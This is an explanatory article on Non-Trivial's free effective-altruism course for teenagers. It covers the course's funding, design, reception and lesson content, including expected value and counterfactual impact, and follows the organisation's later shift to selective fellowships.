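# Non-Trivial's free online course for teenagers, "How to (actually) change the world"

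## What is the course, who made it, and who is it for?

*How to (actually) change the world* is a free, self-paced online course, written for teenagers, about how to do a lot of good. Peter McIntyre released it on 12 July 2022 through Non-Trivial, a non-profit he had founded. At launch it had seven lessons of five to ten minutes each. They introduced ideas such as expected value (weighing each possible outcome of an action by its probability), the good that a donation can do, and the importance of choosing a career well.

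The course's ideas come from effective altruism (EA). In the course's listing on the movement's website, *How to (actually) change the world*, Non-Trivial described EA as "a philosophy and community focused on doing as much good as you can". The philosophy asks people to use evidence and reasoning to compare ways of helping, then to devote their money or careers to the best ones. Someone with £100 to give, for example, would look for the charity that prevents the most deaths for that sum, even if it is on another continent and none of their friends has heard of it. The community consists of the people and organizations that try to follow this philosophy. McIntyre acknowledged at launch that almost none of the course's ideas were original. He and his team contributed the presentation, using short lessons, plain language and quizzes.

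### McIntyre and his reason for making it

While at medical school in Australia, McIntyre co-founded Effective Altruism Australia, which has raised more than $10 million for charities that help the global poor, according to his personal website, *Peter McIntyre and Biscuits*. He then spent nearly five years at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, which gives free career advice to undergraduates and recent graduates. He set up its one-to-one advising and its job board. Partway through, he left to help start a trading firm, Alameda Research, and run its operations. He returned to 80,000 Hours in 2018 and left again in early 2021. He had also built Conceptually, a site that explains one useful concept a week by email and is about as similar to the course as any of his earlier work.

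He had spent seven years studying to be a doctor before he came across the ideas in the course and decided that he could do more good in work other than seeing patients. According to Non-Trivial's listing, he made the course so that learners would not make the same mistakes. 80,000 Hours also often uses medicine as an example. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, argues in *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, an interview published by the Hoover Institution, that being a doctor has a smaller impact than people might think.

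This kind of regret is a reason to reach people before they pick a degree, and the organization did begin with a focus on careers. In June 2022 the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) listed "Non-trivial Pursuits", the organization's first name, as a new project to help teenagers find fulfilling and impactful careers. The course came out a month later, after about two months of work, and was a broader, general introduction to EA. It touched on the importance of career choice, but further lessons on careers were planned and not yet written.

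### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has funded much of the EA movement, gave McIntyre £142,793 (about $165,000) at an early stage to fund a retreat for members of the EA community and the development of a project to introduce high school students to EA. It later gave the new organization £766,380 plus $64,800 (roughly $1,005,000 in total), which it described as general support. It dated this support to July 2022, the month of the launch, in the notice of a later grant.

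The other backer was the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One of its first grants gave Non-trivial Pursuits $1 million for outreach to students, to help them learn about possible careers, build useful skills and prepare to work on the problems the fund thought most urgent (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). The grant came from an open call in which the fund financed 69 of over 1,700 applications, about 4%, and it was one of only 14 open-call grants of $500,000 or more. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, the fund's money came mainly from FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from colleagues including the co-head of Alameda Research. McIntyre had once helped to start Alameda. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

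The two large awards total about $2 million, twice the figure a reader is likely to see first. The EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, puts the funding as of July 2022 at $1 million "from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy". Judging by the entry's edit history, this seems to be because an early version credited $1 million to the Future Fund alone, and an editor later added Open Philanthropy's name without changing the number. The funders' own records are a better guide, but they list awards and contain little information about spending. Both large grants went to the organization as a whole, so they don't show how much the seven web lessons cost.

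The funders' aim is clearer. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, listed the July 2022 grant under "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's own page lists it under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters at least as bad as a worldwide pandemic. Under either description, the grant was for bringing people into a movement. A parent or teacher who comes across the course as a free educational resource should know that, although neither Non-Trivial nor its funders hid it.

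Open Philanthropy had made its case for reaching people this young a year earlier. In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, Bergal and Zabel (2021) invited proposals for programmes for promising people aged 15 to 25. They drew on a survey of about 200 people whom the funder's advisers had identified as able to do good work on the long-term future. On average, these people first came across EA or something like it at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. About a quarter had come across it by 18. Many added that hearing of it before university would have helped them plan their studies, which was also McIntyre's experience.

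The survey is weaker support than it looks. Nearly all the respondents were already doing what the funder wanted people to do, so their answers show when people who accept the ideas would have liked to learn about them, but not how many 16-year-olds would act on them. Open Philanthropy conceded that certain other high school projects had reported less success, but it discounted those results because the projects were less targeted than the ones it had in mind. A website that anyone can join is hard to call targeted, whatever audience its makers hope to reach.

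Bergal and Zabel also called work with young people a sensitive area, because a programme can put them in settings where they have bad experiences. A website where learners meet nobody avoids most of that danger, but it also lacks contact with people already working in the field, which Bergal and Zabel considered one mark of the most promising programmes.

### What a learner met at launch

Learners first signed in with a Google account. The lessons ran on a platform the team had built for the course, and each consisted of a short illustrated text broken up by quiz questions. Learners had to submit an answer to continue, and the site then marked it. One question in the first lesson asked which of several people saves more lives, and a tester who chose a character named Daniela was told "not quite". Some questions required simple arithmetic, and others needed a yes or no, such as whether a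 given charity's work was effective.

The course supplemented this main path with optional footnotes giving references, "nerdy asides" that went deeper into a point, and links to longer reading elsewhere. The site tracked which lessons the learner had finished. It had no deadlines, and no classmates or teacher to discuss ideas with. The course was in beta, an early public version expected to have faults, and McIntyre asked readers of the EA Forum to send him errors, confusing passages and anything likely to put off the young people he wanted to reach.

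EA already had introductions, and McIntyre explained in the announcement why it needed another. He wrote that Non-Trivial and 80,000 Hours shared the goal of getting more people working on the world's most important problems. But 80,000 Hours aimed at university students and older people, and it offered far more material, all of it about career decisions and much of it for readers who already knew EA well. Non-Trivial aimed at teenagers and kept its lessons short, with quizzes to hold their attention.

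The second comparison was with the guided introductions that the movement calls fellowships or virtual programmes, in which a small group reads set texts over several weeks and meets to discuss them. (These are different from the Fellowship, a selective programme that Non-Trivial later ran.) McIntyre granted that the course lacked this community, which some participants considered one of the most valuable parts of the guided introductions. He presented the course as a first taste for people who wanted to know what they would be learning before committing to several weeks, and for the much larger number who had never heard of EA. The listing likewise recommends the course to people who have not yet completed an introduction to EA.

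### "Talented teenagers"

McIntyre told adults on the EA Forum that the course was for "talented teenagers", though people who were older, or even a bit younger, might still find it useful. In the discussion under the announcement, he explained that he tried to keep the word "teenager" off the site and wrote as if for himself at his current age, but without the knowledge. The listing also sets no age limits. He had good reason to describe the audience differently to learners, because several people in the discussion thought a clever 16-year-old would avoid anything labelled as being for 16-year-olds.

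The discussion is the best surviving evidence of how people received the design, but it is limited. It has 48 comments, many of them replies from the team, and the first appeared when the version under discussion was at most days old. The commenters were self-selected. Most evidently already knew EA and were guessing what their younger selves would have liked, and only one said she was in high school.

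She had taken an introductory and an in-depth fellowship, and was overwhelmed by the amount of unfamiliar information and big words in them. She found the course far more accessible to people her age, and liked how it looked. Her comparison with guided programmes is useful because she had tried both. It is weaker evidence of how newcomers would find the course, because she already knew the material after two fellowships, which made the lessons easy to read.

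The sharpest complaint came from a commenter who had found EA as a teenager and thought the colourful, cute design would suit 13- and 14-year-olds. From about 15, they wrote, it would have given them a reason to leave and read whatever adults were reading. The first quiz question, which was simple arithmetic, felt like being talked down to, and the course reminded them of a compulsory "Value Education" class they used to skip in favour of something harder. A second person agreed about material pitched at adolescents. Others saw nothing childish in the design, and pointed out that start-ups use the same style for adults and that Khan Academy and Coursera look similar. In a long critique, one person found the footnotes and "TL;DR" summaries too academic for teenagers. The comments are too divided to show whether the tone was right. McIntyre said he was not at all sure of it himself, and asked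 for examples of anything condescending.

He conceded that the early questions might be too easy and that the later lessons did not build enough on one another. He planned to work on that soon and hoped to add harder kinds of questions, up to open written answers.

McIntyre was less willing to change the compulsory quizzes. One commenter found them condescending because they implied that the makers knew better and the learner was there to be judged, and would have found the same questions friendlier as optional puzzles. McIntyre answered that quizzes were "by far our most popular feature" among the users he was interviewing, and that anyone who wanted to skip one could type in a dummy answer. Typing in a dummy answer saves time, but it doesn't address the objection, because the learner is still being tested and now has to fake a response.

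One reader wrote that having to make an account had stopped them from looking at the content at all, and others asked why it was necessary and how many visitors it turned away. McIntyre replied that an account let learners track their progress, another favourite feature, and that EA could otherwise seem an overwhelming sea of links. Opening the lessons to visitors without an account was on the team's list of things to consider. To find out how many people left at the sign-in page, the team would have needed an A/B test, showing the page to only some visitors and comparing how many in each group carried on, but the site did not yet have enough traffic to run one.

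McIntyre's replies therefore rely mostly on the interviews, which are weak evidence on the problems the critics raised. People who agree to talk about a course mostly liked it enough to stay. A 16-year-old who closed the tab after seeing the cartoons or the request for a Google account would not have been interviewed, and so could not have told him that the quizzes were annoying.

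## What do the lessons teach, and do the arguments hold?

McIntyre published the titles of all seven launch lessons, but only fragments of the text are still on record. A tester commented at length on the first two lessons. Other EA Forum readers quoted quiz questions and a passage from the site, and one of them copied out part of the seventh lesson. A student also posted unfinished, undated notes titled "Non-Trivial Course Notes".

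| Lesson | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 1. You can save lives without medical training | Earning to give, and a quiz on which of several people saves more lives |
| 2. How not to throw away your best shot | How much time a person has left, with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's career as an example |
| 3. Most attempts to help don't work | Title only, though a quiz question about PlayPumps probably belongs here |
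| 4. We radically improved the world, and could again | Title only |
| 5. Identifying and tackling prejudice | Title only |
| 6. Real impact isn't replaceable | Title only, though the student's notes on counterfactuals probably belong here |
| 7. Making decisions under uncertainty | Expected value, with a definition and a coin-flip example |

Other EA introductions can't reliably fill the gaps in what is known about the lessons. *Learn the core ideas of Effective Altruism* describes a week of the movement's eight-week programme, called "Radical Empathy", on whether people should care about the suffering of animals. The lesson on prejudice may have covered the same question, or it may have been about racism.

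Besides the lessons on careers, McIntyre planned others on emerging technologies and on how much impact varies between actions. EA writers often claim that it varies enormously, and that the best ways of working on a problem might achieve 100 times more than others for the same effort. Even some people within the movement dispute this. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* first had the blunter title "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals", and its author softened some of the conclusions in 2024.

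### Saving lives by donating

The first lesson teaches that learners could do "a heroic amount of good" in any job through earning to give, which means choosing or keeping a job partly to donate much of the income to effective charities. The argument requires that some charities can prevent a death for a few thousand dollars and that many people in rich countries can afford to give that much every year. If both are true, an accountant can save lives by donating.

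The evidence for the first premise is good. GiveWell (2024), a non-profit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, estimated that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500 on average. Its figure was similar when the course launched. Its example then was a $7.2 million grant in 2020 for mosquito nets in Guinea, at about $4,500 per life. GiveWell expected the grant to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 people, or one life for every 940 nets. Saving a life costs much more than the few dollars for a net because most people who sleep under one would have survived without it.

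In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The grant went to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets and helps distribute them. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. At that price, someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it saves roughly one life a year.

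These figures come from models, because nobody can identify the particular children who would have died, but the models are backed by field evidence. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell's researchers also compared nearby Congolese households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets, and found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. "Yes" is therefore a well-supported answer to the course's quiz question about whether AMF was likely to be helping the world.

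The tester was more worried about the emphasis. They thought the lesson gave learners one solution, earning to give, before letting them explore any others, and that teenagers might prefer something they could take part in directly. They imagined a nutritionist who donates nothing but helps an organization advise farming families on which crops prevent malnutrition, and compared her with a donor who knows little about nutrition but pays for vitamin A supplements. It isn't obvious which of them saves more lives, even if we know the size of the donation.

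In the lesson's defence, donating is the easiest place to start, because anyone with an income can do it and a teenager can check the arithmetic. The course also brought up career choice elsewhere. But the phrase "in any job" is too strong, because some jobs do harm that donations don't make up for. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund helped pay for the course, was the best-known person earning to give, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding his company's customers.

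The tester also objected to being marked wrong on the question about who saves more lives. They thought it had no right answer, and that the site should only mark answers wrong in cases like arithmetic or reading comprehension. If the table that came with the question gave each person's donations and the cost of saving a life, then the question was arithmetic and marking it was reasonable. But the right answer would still depend on assumptions, such as how many lives each person's own work saves. The course's listing promised that learners would be able to "think more critically" by the end. Asking them which assumption would change the answer would have been better practice for that than telling them "not quite".

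### Why well-meant programmes fail

PlayPumps were merry-go-rounds that pumped water while children played on them. The course had a yes-or-no question on whether they were effective, and the expected answer was presumably no. According to *Hijacked by Altruism*, a short post on a personal blog, the project raised tens of millions, but the children soon got tired and their mothers had to push the merry-go-rounds to get water. The post also says ordinary pumps were more efficient and cost a quarter as much. A blog post is a weak source for those figures, but it is easy to believe that donors paid for an appealing idea when they didn't have to rely on the pumps themselves.

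The student's notes describe a less obvious failure, Scared Straight, an American programme that took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Participants committed fewer crimes as the years went by, and people took this as proof that the programme worked. But young people who had not taken part committed even fewer. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* also reports that crime fell more slowly among participants than in a control group, and concludes that the programme increased crime overall. It gives no figures, but randomized trials, in which chance decides who takes part, have on average also found more offending among participants.

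The example suits teenagers because the mistake is easy to make. Many young people who break the law stop as they get older, even without help, so almost any programme for them will seem to work unless someone compares the participants with similar people who didn't take part.

PlayPumps and Scared Straight show that a popular programme can fail, or do harm, while its supporters think it is succeeding. But they can't establish the claim in the lesson's title, that *most* attempts to help don't work, because people remember and retell the worst failures. That would take results from a broad sample of programmes that weren't chosen for being bad.

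### Counterfactual impact and the choice of a career

Scared Straight looked good until someone asked what would have happened without it. Your counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. McIntyre wrote most of the entries on his earlier site, Conceptually, so its entry *Counterfactuals* is a reasonable guide to how he explained the idea, although it is not the lesson itself. *Counterfactuals* describes someone collapsing in front of you while a paramedic is standing by. If you push the paramedic aside and perform CPR yourself, you have probably achieved little even if the patient lives, because the paramedic would have saved them anyway. 80,000 Hours adds that you damage the patient's spine, which the paramedic would not have done, so your counterfactual impact is negative even though you appear to have saved a life.

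Conceptually applies the same reasoning to careers, arguing that if you don't study medicine, someone nearly as good will. This matters because a career is most people's largest resource, which seems to be what the second lesson meant by "your best shot". Volunteering for an hour a week over 40 years is about 2,000 hours, compared with 80,000 in a working life, so a modestly better choice of job can outweigh decades of volunteering.

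The size of the resource is hard to dispute, but the claim about replacement is weaker. The person who takes your place at medical school gives up whatever they would have done instead, and that may have been useful too. You may also be better at the job than they are. 80,000 Hours makes this second point itself, and its further reading includes an article called "Replaceability isn't as important as we've suggested". So a teenager who wants to be a doctor should ask what they would add, but it could still be quite a lot.

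Counterfactuals also give odd results when people work together. Suppose two people are both essential to a project that helps 100 others. If either had stayed at home, nobody would have benefited, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and these add up to 200. EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* lists an essay by Nuño Sempere, "Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals", named after a method from game theory that divides the credit so that it adds up to the real total. Each person here would get 50. That is a better way to divide credit, but someone deciding whether to join a partner they know has already committed still needs the counterfactual, because all 100 people depend on their choice.

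GiveWell's Congo grant shows how much difference this can make. It pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them are additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, GiveWell expects it to spend that money on delivery alone. The cost is about $6 per additional net, twice the cost per net if all 92 million are counted.

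*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that a learner's own £20 still matters to AMF after the grant. GiveWell rates the grant as about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and it currently funds programmes that reach at least 6 times. AMF's next project could therefore be noticeably less cost-effective and still be well worth funding.

The student applied the idea to their own life and asked whether the world would be better if they hadn't entered hackathons and programming competitions. It's a good sign that they carried the idea beyond the examples. But the question is a harsh test for a teenager, because most of what they gain from a hackathon is skill they will use years later.

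### Overlooked problems

80,000 Hours thinks the main lesson of counterfactuals is to work on neglected problems, meaning those that get few people and resources for their size. If thousands of capable people already work on a problem, they have probably taken the most promising opportunities, and without the newcomer, someone else would soon do the same work. The first few people to work on a problem can expect to make more difference.

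To illustrate this, Non-Trivial's site said that many clever people were trying to cure cancer, but far fewer were working to prevent an outbreak of an engineered disease or to govern advanced AI safely, "because those issues are less widely-known". The difference in numbers is plausible, though the passage gives no figures. The explanation is less convincing, because people may also avoid a problem that they think is unlikely to happen or can't see how to make progress on, and these can be good reasons. AI is also much more widely discussed now than it was in 2022. Neglect is only a reason to work on a problem if the problem is also large and more work would help.

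One commenter suggested different wording that asks people to imagine being among the first to realise that cancer or climate change was a problem, and then to consider that there are problems like that today. They liked it partly because it didn't name anything "strange" at first, which they thought would make listeners more welcoming when a strange problem did come up. McIntyre replied that he would soon change the site to something like this.

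Another commenter liked the new wording but warned that on its own it could sound "epistemically fishy", giving people good reason to distrust it. They argued that anyone who claims to have rare and important knowledge is probably wrong, and that cults and scams make the same claim. They believed that people in EA did have good grounds for their views, and wanted the course to explain those grounds straight away, including why to be confident when most of the public was not.

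That is the right remedy, and it counts in favour of the original version. A sceptical 16-year-old can look up how many people work on cancer and how many work on engineered pandemics, but not how many work on an unnamed problem. Leaving out the odd examples until the reader is receptive may be more persuasive, but it gives students less to check in a course that was supposed to teach them to check claims.

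### Expected value

Work on a neglected problem often has a small chance of a very large benefit. The seventh lesson offered expected value as a way for donors to compare that with a sure thing like nets. The EA Handbook (2022), in *Expected Value*, linked to the lesson eleven days after the launch, and that September a reader, John Walker, quoted its definition in a comment: "expected value = likelihood of option x value of option".

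Walker pointed out that this leaves out a step. To find an expected value, you multiply the value of *each* possible outcome by its probability and then add up the results:

expected value = (probability 1 × value 1) + (probability 2 × value 2) + …

The lesson's example was a 50% chance of winning $1, which has an expected value of 50 cents. The short definition gives the right answer there only because losing is worth $0.

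In other cases the missing step can reverse a decision. Conceptually's *Expected Value* describes a drug that gives an extra year of healthy life in 60% of cases and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.6 years. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory* describes one that gives two good years with a probability of 0.4 but takes away half a year when it fails. A learner who counts only the successful outcome gets 0.8 years and picks the second drug. Subtracting the failures (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) lowers its value to 0.5 years, so the first drug is better. Conceptually has almost the same faulty definition as the lesson but works through its example correctly, so the error looks like careless wording rather than a misunderstanding. It still mattered to at least one other reader, who told Walker that his version had helped greatly.

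An invented example, not from the course, shows how expected value and counterfactual impact fit together. A donor can fund a programme that is certain to benefit 500 people, or one with a 10% chance of benefiting 10,000 and a 90% chance of benefiting nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 people, twice that of the first. But if 80% of the second programme's benefit would have happened anyway, only 200 of those 1,000 would benefit because of the donor. The first programme is then better, provided that nobody else would have funded it.

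Some people would choose the sure programme even in the first case, because the other one fails nine times out of ten. Conceptually acknowledges that avoiding risk can be rational, and gives the example of insurance, which costs more than it pays out on average but which many people sensibly buy because going bankrupt is so bad. This reasoning is weaker for donations. Extra money matters less to you the more you already have, but the ten-thousandth person a programme helps benefits as much as the first. There is still a case for caution if the donor makes only one such choice, because expected value, read as a long-run average as Walker suggests, is then a weaker reason to take the risk.

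A bigger difficulty is that the probabilities are often guesses. Effective Altruism Concepts cites a warning from GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky against taking expected value estimates literally. Estimates are uncertain even for nets, which researchers have studied for years. GiveWell's best guess for the Congo grant was 16 times its benchmark, but the middle half of its range ran from 5.4 to 20.8. GiveWell also admitted in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, a review in which it looked for flaws in its own work, that it had taken uncertain data on disease too much at face value. Nobody has comparable data on whether one more person working on AI governance will prevent a disaster. Two sensible people could disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand, and multiplying it by a very large number of lives doesn't resolve their disagreement.

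80,000 Hours' *Expected value* replies that nobody can know all the effects of their actions, and that people already weigh risks in daily life. For example, most people would refuse a free beer if it had a 1% chance of being poisoned. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for certainty, but the drinker knows the odds, so the example doesn't show how to decide when they are unknown.

When the odds are unknown, it helps to ask how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. In the invented example, the riskier programme has the higher expected value as long as its chance of success is above 5%, so the donor doesn't need to know that the chance is exactly 10%. If 80% of the benefit would have happened anyway, the chance would have to be above 25%.

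## How many students took it, did schools use it, and what became of it?

There seems to be no public count of how many people signed up for the course or finished it. A search of McIntyre's EA Forum posts, the course's listing, the funders' grant notices and the annual reports of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed Non-Trivial until 2025, found neither figure. It also found no school, teacher or club that used the course. Non-Trivial may still be able to work out both numbers, because learners signed in with Google accounts and the site recorded which lessons they finished.

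The only hint about usage is from soon after the launch, when McIntyre told a commenter that the site did not yet have enough traffic for an A/B test. He had written in the announcement that finding enough people who wanted to use the platform would matter most in deciding whether to keep developing it. Non-Trivial later stopped presenting the course, but no source gives a reason, so we don't know whether low usage was the cause.

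Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) covers almost exactly the course's first year. It describes Non-Trivial as running an online fellowship, with over 100 fellows in each cohort, more than 25,000 applicants and more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers, but doesn't mention the course. A charity given one paragraph will choose its best results, so the course was probably not one of them, but we can't tell from this how many people used it.

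The previous year's report, Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022), describes Non-Trivial Pursuits as running an eight-week intensive programme, although neither the course nor the Fellowship had launched by that June. This is probably because the charity wrote the report late. The Charity Commission's filing record, *Accounts and annual returns*, shows that the annual return for that year arrived in October 2023, 159 days overdue. By then Non-Trivial was running an eight-week fellowship.

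### Schools

It isn't clear that Non-Trivial ever tried to get the course into schools. The launch announcement asked readers to send the course to teenagers they knew and to post about it on social media, but made no request of teachers.

The partnerships listed in later reports are with competitions, not schools, and Non-Trivial used them to find strong applicants for its selective programmes. In the year to June 2024, Effective Ventures recorded relationships with the International Olympiad in Informatics, the International Science and Engineering Fair, the World Schools Debating Championships and the American Mathematics Competitions. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) adds others, including the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad.

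Even a record of school use would need careful reading. SHIC (Students for High-Impact Charity), a separate EA project, ran workshops for high school students in North America before it stopped. One explanation in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* was that students had been less engaged than post-programme surveys suggested, and so didn't want to do more. The team also thought email was a poor way to reach people of that age, which is a reason not to assume that Non-Trivial's 100,000 newsletter subscribers all read the newsletter, let alone took the course.

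### From the course to the Fellowship

The first Fellowship launched in December 2022, five months after the course, and McIntyre announced it on the EA Forum in January 2023 (*Non-Trivial Fellowship*). It lasted eight weeks and was open to people aged 14 to 20 who had not yet started university, with no knowledge of EA required. The first cohort came from the EU and the UK. Fellows received $500 to start a research, policy or entrepreneurial project and competed for up to $30,000 in prizes.

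Anyone could take the course, and all seven lessons together took about an hour, whereas the Fellowship picked a small group and expected them to make something. Readers had complained that the course's first quiz question was too easy, but one reader of the Fellowship announcement objected that its admission quiz was essentially an IQ test, heavy on English vocabulary and probability, which would favour native speakers.

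By October 2023 Non-Trivial was planning around the Fellowship. In *Two positions at Non-Trivial* (2023), McIntyre advertised two jobs running it and hoped to have room for 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024. The post doesn't mention the course. In *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* (2024), McIntyre reported that 132 fellows had graduated that year, short of the target of 350, after the team cancelled two of its three planned cohorts to concentrate on hiring.

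At some point in this period, the course stopped being publicly visible. A reader commented on the original launch announcement that the website no longer presented the short course. "Now it is all about the fellowship," they wrote, and asked whether there was a reason. The comment has no visible reply.

The EA Forum entry on Non-Trivial changed in the same way. It used to describe Non-Trivial as an online platform that introduced talented teenagers to EA ideas. An editor changed this to an online fellowship that helped them start projects, and cited McIntyre's job advertisement, so the edit dates from October 2023 or later. In the 2024 review, McIntyre wrote that it had been only two years since "our first program". That is right if he was counting from the first Fellowship, but the course was almost two and a half years old by then.

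### Who paid for the later programmes

Funding also shifted to the Fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave general support in 2022, but in 2023 it gave $315,894 in May and £1,019,088 (about $1.26 million) in October specifically for the Fellowship. Neither 2023 grant notice mentions the course.

In December 2024 McIntyre announced that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, was unexpectedly leaving high school programmes altogether. Non-Trivial had funding for most of 2025 but was looking for about $1 million for 2026, and another $360,000 to keep its 2024 capacity in the meantime. The review gives no reason for Good Ventures' exit, but it quotes Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who wanted to see the organization funded and said that Open Philanthropy's estimates put it above the funder's bar for cost-effectiveness. So the exit is poor evidence that the Fellowship had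 failed, and it came after Non-Trivial had moved away from the course.

Good Ventures lists a final "exit grant" of $916,374 over two years, awarded in April 2025, for the fellowship and scholarship programme. Together with the two grants from 2023, it brings funding for the later programmes to about $2.5 million, roughly a quarter more than the organization's two large awards in 2022.

Non-Trivial also left Effective Ventures that month, as part of the charity's plan to make all its projects independent. In July 2025 McIntyre advertised for a new chief executive, according to the list of posts on the EA Forum. Early the next year, *Do you know exceptional high school students?* reported that Non-Trivial was exploring a formal integration with Leaf, which also runs selective online courses for teenagers, and that the two were running separate cohorts in the meantime. Later in 2026 Non-Trivial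 moved under Leaf's US charity but kept its own programmes. Jonah Boucher now leads the work full-time, McIntyre is an adviser, and a new funder, Carina Initiatives, has committed money for several years.

### Can you still take the course?

Students probably can't take the course any more by any route that Non-Trivial still promotes, though it is unconfirmed whether the lessons still work. The listing on the movement's website, *How to (actually) change the world*, gave the course's dates as 1 January to 31 December 2025 and now has a notice that applications have closed.

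That notice is weaker evidence than it seems, because a self-paced course that anyone can join has no applications to close. The site may show the notice on any course whose end date has passed. The 2025 dates also don't show that anyone was maintaining the lessons that year. According to the listing's biography, McIntyre had spent "most of the last 5 years" at 80,000 Hours, which he left in early 2021, so someone probably reused text from around the launch.

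The old pages may still exist. One link in the launch discussion goes to an "archive" address on Non-Trivial's website, which is a place to start looking. Before planning a class around the course, a teacher would need to check that a student can sign in and get to the end of the seventh lesson.

Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program, called the Finalist Program until the end of 2024, is the closest replacement in subject. According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, a page in a directory of student opportunities, it is a free four-week online programme for people aged 14 to 20. Participants explore their values, compare global problems and plan a career, using weekly worksheets and discussions on Discord. But applicants first spend about 45 minutes on brainteasers and puzzles, nearly as long as the whole course took, and most of them don't get in. The later programmes therefore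 don't replace the course for teenagers who only want to find out whether the ideas are interesting.

### Completion figures from other programmes

Anyone looking for the course's results will soon find impressive numbers, but they belong to other programmes.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25,000 | Applications to the Fellowship by October 2023 | Not a completion figure |
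| 132 | Fellows who graduated in 2024 | About 150 selected, from more than 10,000 applications |
| 417 (78%) | Students who completed the Research Foundations Program in early 2026 | 532 accepted, from 3,823 applicants |
| 125 (91%) | Fellows who finished a project in summer 2026 | 137 accepted |
| 657 | "Independent Learners" who completed a Leaf course in winter 2026 | Number who started not given |
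| 470 | "Independent Learners" who completed a Leaf course in summer 2026 | Number who started not given |

Free online courses that anyone can join have much lower completion rates. For example, peer-reviewed figures for an astronomy course on the teaching platform Coursera show that 25,379 people registered, about 14,900 opened the course, 4,275 completed at least one assignment and 1,607 passed. That means 6% of those who registered passed, or 11% of those who opened the course and 38% of those who completed at least one assignment.

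Selective programmes have higher completion rates partly because of whom they count. Signing up for a free course takes a minute, so many of the people who register are only having a look. At the Research Foundations Program, such people would have given up during the puzzles and never been counted among the 532 accepted students. The 417 who finished are 11% of all 3,823 applicants, the same as the astronomy course's rate among people who opened it. That isn't a fair measure of the programme, which turned most applicants away, but it shows how much of the gap can come from the choice of denominator.

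The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences, because the fellowship has several features that the course lacked. Non-Trivial chooses fellows who are good at its puzzles and wanted a place enough to apply. Fellows have deadlines and can win money, and staff and other students notice when they stop.

Completion rates within a single programme also depend on which students are counted. Leaf reports that 320 students earned certificates in its selective winter course in 2026, or 87% of those who enrolled. But it had accepted 11.2% of 3,901 applicants, or about 437 people, so about 73% of those accepted finished.

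Leaf's Independent Learners are a closer comparison for Non-Trivial's course. Leaf invites all its applicants, including those it rejects, to complete a course on their own. If all 657 people who did so in winter were rejected applicants, they made up about 19% of those rejected. The same calculation for the summer gives about 15%. The rate among people who started must be higher, because some of those invited will never have opened the course. But everyone invited had just applied to study this kind of material, and was probably keener than a typical visitor to a free website.

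None of these rates is a good estimate for *How to (actually) change the world*. The astronomy course had nearly 18 hours of video, plus quizzes and essays, so finishing Non-Trivial's seven short lessons was far easier. But Non-Trivial's learners had less reason to finish, as far as we know, because there's no record of a certificate. Completion rates also don't fully measure what people get from a course. Many people who never earn a certificate from an open course still study a lot of it, and a teenager who changed their plans after reading one lesson got more from Non-Trivial's course than one who typed dummy answers into all seven.

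### The review of students' independence

In 2024 Non-Trivial reviewed participants' "intellectual autonomy", meaning whether they were forming their own views about the ideas in its programmes, particularly those associated with EA. According to McIntyre's review of that year, the team then rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of EA, and held events and online discussions about that criticism. It also changed its prize criteria so that a project's score wouldn't depend on which problem it addressed.

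The review concerned the selective programmes, and we found no evidence that Non-Trivial revised the seven lessons as a result. McIntyre listed the changes but not what the reviewers had found, so we don't know whether students had been adopting the staff's opinions or the team was being careful. Either way, staff who believed in these ideas decided that their materials needed to leave students more room to disagree.

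Prizes are the clearest example of this influence. In October 2023 Non-Trivial said its mission was to build a community to solve the world's most pressing problems, which it believed were existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) such as advanced AI. A 16-year-old who knows this and wants to win has a reason to choose AI, even if nobody tells her to. This influence may lead to good decisions. One prizewinner wrote that he had been interested in cybersecurity and finance and now planned to work on AI safety or whatever else would have a high impact. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the arguments convinced a student like him or he adopted the priorities of the adults around him.

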